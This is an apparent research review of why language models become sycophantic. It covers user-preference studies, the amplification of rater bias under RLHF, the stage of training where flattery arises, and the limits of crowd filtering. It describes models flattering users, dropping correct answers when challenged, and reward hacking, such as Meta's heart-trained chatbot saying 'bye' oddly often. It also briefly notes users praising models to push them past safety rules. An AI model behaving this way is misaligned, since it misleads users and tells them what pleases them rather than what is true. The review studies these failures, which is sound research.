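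Much of this preference for agreement is harmless, because it appears when users are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model might still learn from such data that agreement is good in general. The 23.4-point margin in Chatbot Arena for agreeing with wrong moral and interpersonal claims is more troubling. Arena voters also favoured agreement more strongly when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8), whereas in HH-RLHF the margin fell from 12.5 points to 2.9 as the stakes rose.

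Unlike the regression by Sharma and colleagues, these margins don't adjust for other qualities of the answers. The two answers in an Arena comparison usually come from different models, so voters may have liked the more agreeable answer for its clarity or detail. Still, if people generally liked flattery, all three collections should have shown similar results, but their results differed.

### Persuasive wrong answers

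Sharma and colleagues also tested what happens when agreeing with the user means saying something false. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. For each prompt they prepared a correction without an explanation, a correction with one, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the misconception. To make the sycophantic answers convincing, they generated 4,096 drafts of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

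The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure probably reflects the appeal of a full, polished answer as much as the appeal of agreement, because the bare corrections gave no details and the sycophantic answers were the best of thousands of drafts. The reward model was also trained partly on judgements by AI, so its scores don't reflect human preferences alone.

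The team then had crowdworkers compare the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. The crowdworkers generally preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They couldn't check facts online or elsewhere, so they could easily mistake a persuasive answer for a true one. They also didn't necessarily hold the misconceptions themselves. The experiment therefore tested whether they could spot a persuasive falsehood, and it provides little evidence about whether people like having their own beliefs confirmed.

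### Advice about personal conflicts

The best-known evidence on this question comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two, people imagined being the person whom users of a Reddit forum had judged to be at fault in a dispute, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people chatted for eight turns about a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

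In the live chats, people who received the endorsing version rated its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher. They also had more trust in its competence and honesty. The relative differences ranged from 8% to 13%.

The flattery also changed how people saw the conflict. Those who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on the seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received support. In the paper's 2025 preprint, participants called the two versions objective or fair at similar rates, so few seem to have noticed the flattery.

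However, the comparison version was harsh. According to the preprint, its instructions were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have preferred the endorsing version mainly because they disliked being condemned. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

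*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) filled part of this gap by including a neutral chatbot that set out several points of view. It isn't an independent replication, because Cheng and Lee were among its authors. In one experiment, 500 people had short conversations with sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, without being told which was which, and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected from an even split. People who picked it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one more often valued its objectivity.

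In another experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot did better than the neutral one at giving emotional support and making people feel recognised, but the two were about equal on practical advice and new perspectives. Users may therefore be accurately reporting that a conversation felt supportive. Developers make a mistake when they treat that approval as a judgment of the advice.

Over three weeks of conversations every other day, participants consistently found the sycophantic chatbot more understanding and helpful than the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot.

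Some of the harm was harder to reproduce. In a further study with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other party more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. The measures differed from Cheng's, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result on apologies, but it does suggest that the disapproving chatbot caused part of the earlier effect, perhaps by making people more contrite.

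### Does more flattery win more approval?

If users simply rewarded flattery, they would always rate a more sycophantic chatbot higher. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one that put accuracy ahead of agreement, one mildly sycophantic and one strongly sycophantic. In one study, 200 people discussed contested topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. In another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written.

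Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. The ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 55% for the accurate version and 90% for the strongly sycophantic one. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest preference for extra flattery. Even so, the result fits a pattern in which people dislike being contradicted but don't place much value on additional praise.

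That is only partly reassuring, because participants didn't penalize the strongly sycophantic version either. In a separate test that repeatedly challenged the models' answers to factual questions, the strongly sycophantic version was 8.7% accurate, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 81.9% for the accurate one. People discussing opinions or polishing an email have little chance to notice such a weakness, so their ratings won't reflect it.

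People can recognise flattery when it is plain enough. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated deliberately sycophantic chatbots more than two standard deviations above restrained ones on a sycophancy questionnaire. The questionnaire measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement separately, and their correlations with people's intention to use a chatbot ranged from about −0.2 to 0.3. Training on approval might therefore remove some kinds of flattery while strengthening others.

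Recognising flattery may not protect people from it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a sycophantic chatbot, some of them under a banner warning that it was sycophantic. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it swayed them. Adding such labels might therefore make users' ratings more sceptical without making the conversations any less harmful.

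### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Most of these studies used paid participants, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used reactions from the public to Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. Users could press on an answer and give it a heart, which Meta called a "love" reaction, but they did so for only about one message in a thousand. The team chose this signal partly because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active a week or two later.

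The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. It then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. The predicted-heart reward was weighted zero in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third.

In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the second and third versions received 9.7% and 28% more hearts than the first. Hearts were rare, rising from about 1,000 per million messages for the first version to 1,097 for the second and 1,280 for the third. The 28% increase is well beyond chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 19%.

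As hearts increased, scores on Meta's own helpfulness measure fell, by 4% in the second version and 16% in the third. The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but did not get longer. The biggest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The third version also started saying goodbye at odd moments. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have received one. The chatbot learned to use the word in 2.8% of its messages, compared with 0.7% for the version trained without hearts. In one conversation it answered a run of gibberish with one farewell after another. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by copying something that goes along with approval instead of doing what people approved of.

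The experiment shows that training on approval can change a live chatbot's behaviour and win more approval. It is weaker evidence of sycophancy, meaning the endorsement of false beliefs, because Han and colleagues measured tone and not whether the chatbot agreed with users who were wrong. However, their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a refusal. Filtering out examples that rewarded unsafe answers helped only slightly, so the team relied on the separate safety reward instead.

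### Praise and complaints in conversation logs

Praise in users' written comments poses a similar problem. Liu and colleagues found praise for harmful answers, some of it from users on Chatbot Arena's website who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it to encourage it to go further. A developer who trained on such praise as a sign of quality would be rewarding the harmful answers.

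Praise may still sometimes reflect a good answer. In WildChat, where people mostly used the chatbot for everyday tasks, the prompts that led to praise were on average better written and more specific than others, perhaps because users were thanking the model for handling a demanding request well. Users were not mainly complaining about refusals, which made up less than 3% of answers in either collection and were about as common before complaints as before praise or among answers chosen at random.

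Complaints can be informative. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* took 1,000 real complaints and had models revise the answers that had prompted them. A larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time when it could see the complaint and 70% when it couldn't. A smaller model improved from 26% to 53%. The exact figures are uncertain because another language model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments on these real conversations agreed only weakly with a human's.

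The same study suggests why some earlier work found feedback unhelpful. The researchers took cases in which only the revision based on the complaint had solved the problem, and asked an AI judge which revision was better. For the larger model's revisions, the judge chose correctly just 34% of the time, missing faults that users had noticed. But the study excluded praise, so it doesn't show that approval is an equally good guide.

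A complaint usually points to something specific that the chatbot got wrong, whereas a heart or a thumbs up shows only that the user was pleased. But complaints can also encourage sycophancy, because users sometimes object to correct answers. When Sharma and colleagues challenged answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", an early Anthropic model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. Training a chatbot to give way to every complaint would make this problem worse.

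### Rating answers to one's own questions

People may be more forgiving of flattery when they are its target. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider two reasons why a rater might prefer an answer that agrees with a false belief. The rater may find agreement kinder, even without sharing the belief, or may share the belief and think the answer is correct.

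The second reason should matter most when people rate answers to their own questions. Someone who believes that a cold climate causes colds may mark down an answer that denies it, while a stranger who doesn't share the belief has no such reason to object. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on such ratings makes chatbots more sycophantic than training on ratings by independent people. John Schulman had suspected something similar about ChatGPT's thumbs ratings.

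Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and no controlled test by anyone else has been found. The closest evidence is Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of datasets. Arena voters, who judge answers to their own questions, favoured agreement with mistaken moral claims by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. However, the two groups also saw different questions and answers, and rated them for different purposes. HH-RLHF's paid raters, who were asked to choose as if they had written the requests, also favoured agreement overall slightly more than Arena voters did.

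The experiments by Cheng and colleagues don't settle it either. Sycophantic advice gained 0.46 points in perceived quality when people discussed their own conflicts, but 0.64 and 0.90 points when they imagined being in someone else's. This appears to contradict the conjecture, but the people in the imagined disputes read one reply instead of holding a conversation, and they rated it from the point of view of the person it flattered.

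A proper test would have users and strangers rate the same pairs of answers to the users' questions, including questions based on a false belief. Researchers would then train one model on each set of ratings to see whether any difference carries over to a chatbot's behaviour. The BlenderBot 3 team came close to the first step when it paid workers to check answers that users had liked. But that check covered all kinds of answers, and the conjecture concerns the much smaller number in which the user was wrong and the chatbot had to either agree or correct them.

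## How does training turn a mild preference into a habit of flattery?

In most the experiments so far, people favoured agreement only modestly. Shapira and colleagues explain mathematically how training can turn a modest preference into a much stronger one. The reward model converts the raters' preference into a small difference in score, and reinforcement learning then amplifies the effect of that difference.

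### How training reweights answers

The account covers prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, either by stating it or through the wording of the question. A model's sycophancy is the share of its answers to these prompts that endorse the belief. Wrong answers to neutral questions don't count, because the user has expressed no belief to endorse. The reward gap is the average score of the answers that endorse the belief minus the average score of those that correct it.

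If a developer perfectly balanced high scores against the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the trained model would give each answer with this probability:

new probability = old probability × exp(beta × reward) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Beta is the strength of optimisation. A developer who weakens the penalty raises beta and lets the model move further towards high scores. An answer's weight is exp(beta × reward), so one extra point of reward multiplies it by about 2.7 when beta is 1 and by about 148 when beta is 5.

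To find the effect on sycophancy, sort the starting model's answers into those that agree and those that correct, and average the weights in each group, counting likelier answers more. Then:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average weight of agreeing answers ÷ average weight of correcting answers)

Agreement therefore rises exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than the others. In the paper, this condition is a positive covariance between agreement and the exponential weight.

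When beta is small, exp(beta × reward) is close to 1 + beta × reward. The two average weights then differ by about beta times the reward gap, so agreement rises if the gap is positive and falls if it is negative.

### A worked example

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. For simplicity, suppose the gap is the same between every agreeing answer and every correction. The ratio of average weights is then exp(0.405 × beta), which equals 1.5 to the power of beta.

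If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 3 to 7. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives the new odds, *o*, and the new probability is *o*/(1 + *o*).

| Beta | Odds of agreeing | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 3/7 = 0.43 | 30% |
| 1 | 3/7 × 1.5 = 0.64 | 39% |
| 5 | 3/7 × 1.5⁵ = 3.25 | 76% |
| 10 | 3/7 × 1.5¹⁰ = 24.7 | 96% |

At a beta of 10, the model almost always agrees, although raters preferred the correction in 40% of comparisons. If only 52% of raters had preferred agreement, the model would agree 49% of the time at the same beta. If 60% had preferred the correction, agreement would fall to 22% at a beta of 1, 5% at 5 and under 1% at 10. Training therefore exaggerates whichever preference the scores contain, including a mild preference for honesty.

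### Why a majority of wins is not enough

The reward gap depends on pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. If a share p of raters choose the agreeing answer, the log-odds for that pair are ln(p/(1 − p)). The average of these log-odds over all such pairs measures the raters' bias, and it equals the reward gap if the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly.

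Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward, because log-odds give heavy weight to lopsided results. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while one in ten is absurd and wins only 2% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the absurd answers' reward is 3.9 points below that of corrections, which makes the average reward for agreement 0.02 points lower than for correction.

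Training on these scores would slightly reduce agreement if optimisation were very weak. At a beta of 1, it would raise agreement from 30% to 37%, because training nearly eliminates the absurd answers and the tactful ones still outscore the corrections. The average score therefore reliably predicts whether agreement will rise or fall only when optimisation is weak. As beta grows, the highest-scoring answers in each group matter more.

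Rare, very high scores can also reverse the effect of training. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, a brilliant one, scores 5. Agreeing answers score half a point higher on average, and at a beta of 0.1 agreement rises from 30% to 31%. At a beta of 1 it falls to 7%, because the brilliant corrections now dominate. The same effect can favour flattery if a few agreeing answers are unusually persuasive, like those Sharma and colleagues picked from thousands of drafts.

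The starting model's certainty also affects how much training changes its behaviour. If it agrees with probability p, the change in agreement is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is close to zero when the model almost always corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence effectively removes the amplification. That holds when optimisation is weak, but less well when it is strong. In the worked example, a model that starts by agreeing 1% of the time would reach 1.5% at a beta of 1 and 7% at 5, but 37% at 10.

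Raters' choices may also not fit any set of scores. In the paper's constructed example with four answers, raters prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. They favour agreement by 0.32 on the log-odds measure, yet the best-fitting reward model gives agreement a slightly lower average score.

Shapira and colleagues prove that the bias still produces a positive reward gap if it is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. For example, if all actual and predicted preferences lie between 20% and 80%, and the predictions for mixed pairs are off by five percentage points on average, any bias above 0.31 is enough. The 60% preference in the worked example gives a bias of 0.405, which is above this threshold.

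Balancing the topics in the training data doesn't remove the bias towards agreement. Raters can favour responses that agree with the user whether the user supports a policy or opposes it. A reward model trained on these choices can learn to reward agreement in general, even though the data contain no political slant.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from a collection by Sharma and colleagues. In some prompts the user suggested an answer. For example, one user asked whether muscle can turn into fat and added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that put accuracy first, then scored all 128 with public reward models.

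Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three reward models tested, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. On most prompts, the correction had the higher average score, so the theory predicts that training on these scores would make a model more honest there.

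The team tested the predicted direction with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model's weights, but a larger N has much the same effect as a higher beta. Only the order of the scores matters, so a tiny lead can have as much effect as a large one. If every agreeing answer scored just above every correction, and the model agreed 30% of the time, the selected answer would agree whenever at least one of the N answers did, which would be 76% of the time with four answers and 97% with ten.

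Real scores overlap more than that, but the behaviour moved as predicted. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive reward gap and less often on prompts with a negative one. The team had measured the gaps on answers from a different model, so this result wasn't guaranteed. However, the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers, so the test shows what happens once a reward model has a bias but provides little evidence about how the bias arose.

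The team also compared a model before and after PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, and found it more sycophantic afterward. They tested only one pair of models, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the reward gap from everything else that changed in training.

The 30% to 40% figure is also uncertain. The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so they may have differed in tone or length, and a reward model may have rewarded a more encouraging style rather than agreement itself. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this but did not control for it. Some prompts also fit the definition of a false belief poorly. One asks for the model's favourite colour, and in one of the listed templates the user suggests the correct answer. If such prompts were counted, some of the positive gaps weren't errors.

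The theory assumes a reward model with unlimited data and a perfectly optimised chatbot. Real training falls short of both, and reward hacking can change the outcome further. Commercial reward models are often larger than the public ones in the test, and may have different biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy persisted in five newer public reward models, including the one that then led RewardBench 2. However, the largest of the five had only 8 billion parameters.

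### Is the flattery there before preference training?

Researchers have disagreed about the origin of sycophancy for years. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large models already agreed with users' opinions after learning only to predict text. Preference training neither added to this tendency nor removed it. A year later, a researcher writing as nostalgebraist repeated the test on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy.

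In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) offer the most direct challenge to blaming preferences for sycophancy. They tested three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, comes between pretraining and preference training. The table shows sycophancy scores, in per cent, just before and after preference training.

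| Model | Abandons a correct answer | Sides with the user's opinion | Flatters when giving advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 → 48.0 | 91.8 → 91.8 | 76.6 → 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 → 63.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 → 45.1 | 84.8 → 92.0 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Every model's score after fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. The biggest increase in flattering advice came during fine-tuning, when Tülu 3's score rose from 47.5% to 74.5%. OLMo 3's largest increase in siding with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

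Yang and colleagues argue that this shifts responsibility from users' preferences to developers' choice of training data. Their evidence doesn't rule out a role for preferences, though. In all three model families, an internal pattern associated with sycophancy was stronger for the preferred answers in the preference data than for the rejected ones. Many of the example answers used in fine-tuning also came from commercial chatbots that had already gone through preference training, so a model could have picked up the effects of human approval by imitation.

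Early flattery is also compatible with the theory of Shapira and colleagues, which describes how training changes an existing rate of agreement but doesn't explain where that rate came from. Their formula applies only if the starting model agrees at least some of the time.

Yao and colleagues offer a way to reconcile many of the older findings. They tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found two behaviours with different origins. Every pretrained model gave some weight to a claim in the prompt, and more if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But pretrained models mostly kept their answers when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every later version gave way more often, including those that had only been fine-tuned. The released models gave way more than half the time on the answers they had held least firmly.

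Preference training had mixed effects on this second behaviour, making Tülu 3 less likely to back down and OLMo 2 more likely. When the user named a specific wrong answer, OLMo 2 adopted it even on all the questions where it had been most certain. Certainty about the facts therefore protects a model less than it seems to. Shapira and colleagues' formula depends on how likely the starting model is to agree once the user has objected, which can be high even when the model was sure of its answer.

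Studies of models' internal workings don't settle which stage of training produces flattery. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found that internal directions for traits such as sycophancy formed within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining, and that adjusting the finished model along those directions still changed its behaviour. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concluded from five model families that later training largely shapes such representations. A model may be able to represent flattery long before it flatters habitually. The later training in the second study also includes fine-tuning as well as preference training.

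Later training can also make the same model more or less sycophantic. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that sycophancy fell roughly tenfold between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, two 70-billion-parameter models that Meta built on the same pretrained weights. It rose 3.6-fold when Mistral 7B became Zephyr 7B through DPO. This fits the theory's claim that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the scores, though neither comparison measured a reward gap.

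### Flattery from neutral comparisons

A result from August 2026 is harder to fit into the theory. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues tested OLMo 3 by asking it factual questions and then telling it that its correct answers were wrong. The model gave in 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% of the time after direct preference optimization (DPO). Yet in the DPO data, 5.9% of the preferred answers agreed with users, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time.

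The team traced most of the increase to the models that wrote the answers. In about half the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. When the team swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on answers from different pairs of writers, the ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the results.

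The trained model had hardly any examples of flattery to copy, and had apparently picked up the large model's general character from many small differences instead. Removing the 60,000 comparisons that seemed most responsible didn't help. DPO implicitly scores every answer, so a reward gap may still have existed, but it can't have come from choices that favoured agreement. Blank and colleagues did not test whether something similar happens with users' votes, but it could if people prefer a more capable model for its quality and that model also gives in more easily.

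The finding by Blank and colleagues also conflicts with a result from Yang and colleagues, who tested the same model and found that DPO raised the rate of abandoned answers by only 3.3 points. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to detailed arguments and citations, and the model already abandoned its answers 60.5% of the time before DPO. Blank and colleagues used short challenges, which left more room for an increase. Both teams found that the rate fell slightly for Tülu 3.

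A developer can create the bias without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an automated judge score answers by values such as empathy and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to favour flattery. After 1,000 training steps, a 3-billion-parameter model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions stressed these values than when they played them down. Stressing randomly chosen values sometimes raised this rate and sometimes lowered it. Placing a profile of the user before the question had a larger effect without any training, averaging 6.97 points across 14 models.

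The evidence against blaming preferences is also limited, because little of it concerns ordinary users. Language models supplied nearly all the preferences used to train OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. GPT-4o learned partly from feedback by the people who had asked the questions, but no open model in these studies learned mainly from such feedback. Meta's experiment with hearts comes closest, but it did not measure agreement with false beliefs.

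## Why can filtering not remove an error that most users share?

Training magnifies the preferences in users' ratings, so a developer might try to filter out bad ratings first. Filters that compare each user with the rest of the crowd worked fairly well against most of the simulated trolls in SafetyMix, but the same filters can make an error worse when most users share it.

### One filter, two crowds

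The numbers in this example are invented. In both cases, 1,000 users independently choose between an accurate answer and a flattering one.

In the first case, 900 users are honest and choose the accurate answer 70% of the time, while 100 are trolls who never choose it. If each user votes once, the accurate answer wins by about 630 votes to 370. After each user has made ten comparisons, the trolls are easy to find because they choose the flattering answer every time. An honest user does that with a probability of 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Removing the trolls raises the accurate answer's share from 63% to 70%.

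If the developer doesn't remove the trolls, they can reverse the result only if they make up more than 1 − 1/(2 × 0.7) of all users, or about 29%. They could hide by choosing the accurate answer three times in ten, since about 1% of honest users score that low by chance. But this would weaken the attack, leaving the accurate answer with 66% of the votes instead of 63%.

The second case has no trolls. Of the 1,000 users, 700 choose the flattering answer 75% of the time, and the other 300, who are more discerning, choose it 25% of the time. The flattering answer therefore wins with 600 of the 1,000 votes (525 + 75). More data only makes this result more certain. In a large population with the same mix of users, the accurate answer would win a majority about 25% of the time among 11 randomly chosen people, 2% of the time among 101, and less than once in a billion times among 1,001.

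If the developer removes users who usually disagree with the majority, this removes the discerning users, because the majority favours flattery. The flattering answer's share then rises to 75%.

| | 900 honest users, 100 trolls | 700 users who favour flattery, 300 who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Winner before filtering | Accurate answer, 63% | Flattering answer, 60% |
| Users the filter removes | The trolls | The discerning users |
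| Winner after filtering | Accurate answer, 70% | Flattering answer, 75% |

A real filter would make some mistakes, but the outcome would be nearly the same as with a perfect one. If it dropped everyone who sided with the majority in fewer than five of ten comparisons, it would remove about 277 of the 300 discerning users in the second case and only 14 of the other 700. Flattery's share would still be about 75%, and the reward gap would rise from 0.41 to 1.10. If a model initially agreed with users' false beliefs 30% of the time, training at a beta of 1 would then raise that rate to 56%, compared with 39% without the filter.

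Filtering individual votes can do even more damage. A model trained on these ratings would predict that the flattering answer wins every comparison, so every vote for the accurate answer would look suspicious. Removing those votes would leave the flattering answer with 100% of the remaining votes.

Real feedback is more varied. If flattery affects only one comparison in ten, a discerning user will agree with the crowd on most of the others, so a filter based on users' overall records will probably keep that user. The filter then does no harm, but it doesn't reduce the preference for flattery either. Most people also prefer a well-explained correction to a flattering falsehood on many questions, so the second case applies only to some kinds of request.

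### How much bad data can an estimate survive?

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that remain reliable when some of the data is bad. It usually begins with a contamination model, which divides the data into a good part and a bad part. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) uses a demanding version, in which a share α of the data comes from the source the researcher wants to learn about and the rest can be anything, including data that an adversary has chosen to mislead.

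An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can move it arbitrarily far from the truth. Suppose five people estimate a building's height at 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52 metres. If the person who said 52 says a million instead, the mean jumps to about 200,000 metres, but the median stays at 50. A single bad value can move the mean any distance, whereas the median has a breakdown point of 50%.

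A majority vote between two answers behaves much like a median. If honest users always chose the accurate answer, it would win as long as trolls made up less than half of users. In the first case the limit is only 29%, because honest users sometimes choose the inaccurate answer too.

Once half the data is bad, no method can guarantee a single correct estimate. Charikar and colleagues explain that the bad half could look exactly like the good half except for a shift in its average, and nothing in the data would show which half to believe. When less of the data is bad, attackers such as the trolls in the first case must choose between hiding and doing damage. Bad data that resembles the good data can shift the result only a little, and bad data that differs a lot is easier to separate out.

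The second case doesn't fit this model well. If "good data" means honest votes, all of the data is good, and a perfect robust method would correctly estimate that users choose flattery 60% of the time. The developer goes wrong only by treating this as evidence that the flattering answer is better. If "good data" means the discerning users' votes, α is 0.3, too low for any method to guarantee the right answer from votes alone.

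### When a larger jury does worse

The idea that many raters will outvote individual mistakes goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the theorem assumes that each juror has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the jurors' errors are independent. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows, and its reliability approaches 100%. If each vote is right 70% of the time, the majority of 14 votes is right 93.8% of the time, according to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026).

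The theorem works in reverse when each user is right less than half the time. In the second case, a randomly chosen user picks the accurate answer only 40% of the time, so adding users makes the majority less likely to pick it.

The size of a majority doesn't show which situation the developer is in. Let p be the chance that each voter is right, and d the number of votes by which the majority wins. If both answers were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the majority is right with this probability:

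1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

For a vote of 8 to 6, d is 2, and the majority has an 84.5% chance of being right if p is 0.7 but a 15.5% chance if p is 0.3. The developer must therefore already know something about how often the voters are right to interpret the vote.

Independence is also hard to achieve. A secret ballot stops jurors from copying one another, but the same lying witness can still mislead them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes, and lists shared evidence, shared ways of thinking, heat and noise as examples. In chatbot feedback, one common cause is the chatbot's answer, since a false but fluent answer can mislead everyone who reads it.

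The philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann have proved a version of the theorem that allows for misleading evidence. As a group grows, its chance of being right approaches the share of questions on which the common causes favor the right answer, plus half the share on which they favor neither answer. Suppose users are right 75% of the time on 80% of questions, and 25% of the time on the rest, where a flattering answer misleads them. Each user is then right 65% of the time overall. The majority of a huge crowd does better, getting 80% of questions right, but it is almost certain to be wrong on the other 20%.

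Voting can even turn a reasonable assumption into an error. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked art professionals to judge whether modern artworks were worth more than $30,000. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of saying yes, but a majority of the panel said yes only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for each person who relied on it. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) describes how, in general, a majority follows the most widely available evidence, which may be wrong.

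### Two explanations for the same votes

A developer who sees only the votes from the second case cannot tell which answer is accurate. Answer X gets 75% of the votes from one group, which makes up 70% of users, and 25% of the votes from everyone else. X may be inaccurate but flattering, and most users like flattery, or X may be accurate, and 30% of users are poor judges or trolls. Both explanations predict the same votes, however many the developer collects. Any method that uses only the votes will therefore give the same result in both situations and be wrong in one of them.

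Asking people how confident they are doesn't help filter out an error that most of them share. Most of the people Prelec and colleagues questioned said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but people who got this wrong were about as confident as those who got it right.

The team also proved that no method based only on votes and confidence can reliably identify the correct answer, even with an unlimited number of perfectly rational respondents. In their example, two thirds of people answer "yes" to each of two questions. Both times, those who say "yes" are 67% sure and those who say "no" are 83% sure. Yet the correct answer is "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. The questions differ in what everyone knew beforehand and in how much each person's own evidence revealed, neither of which shows up in the votes or confidence ratings.

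*The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2023) describes a related result by Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky. They showed that without very strong assumptions about people's evidence, a researcher can't learn the truth from people's estimates of how likely something is, even with infinitely many people.

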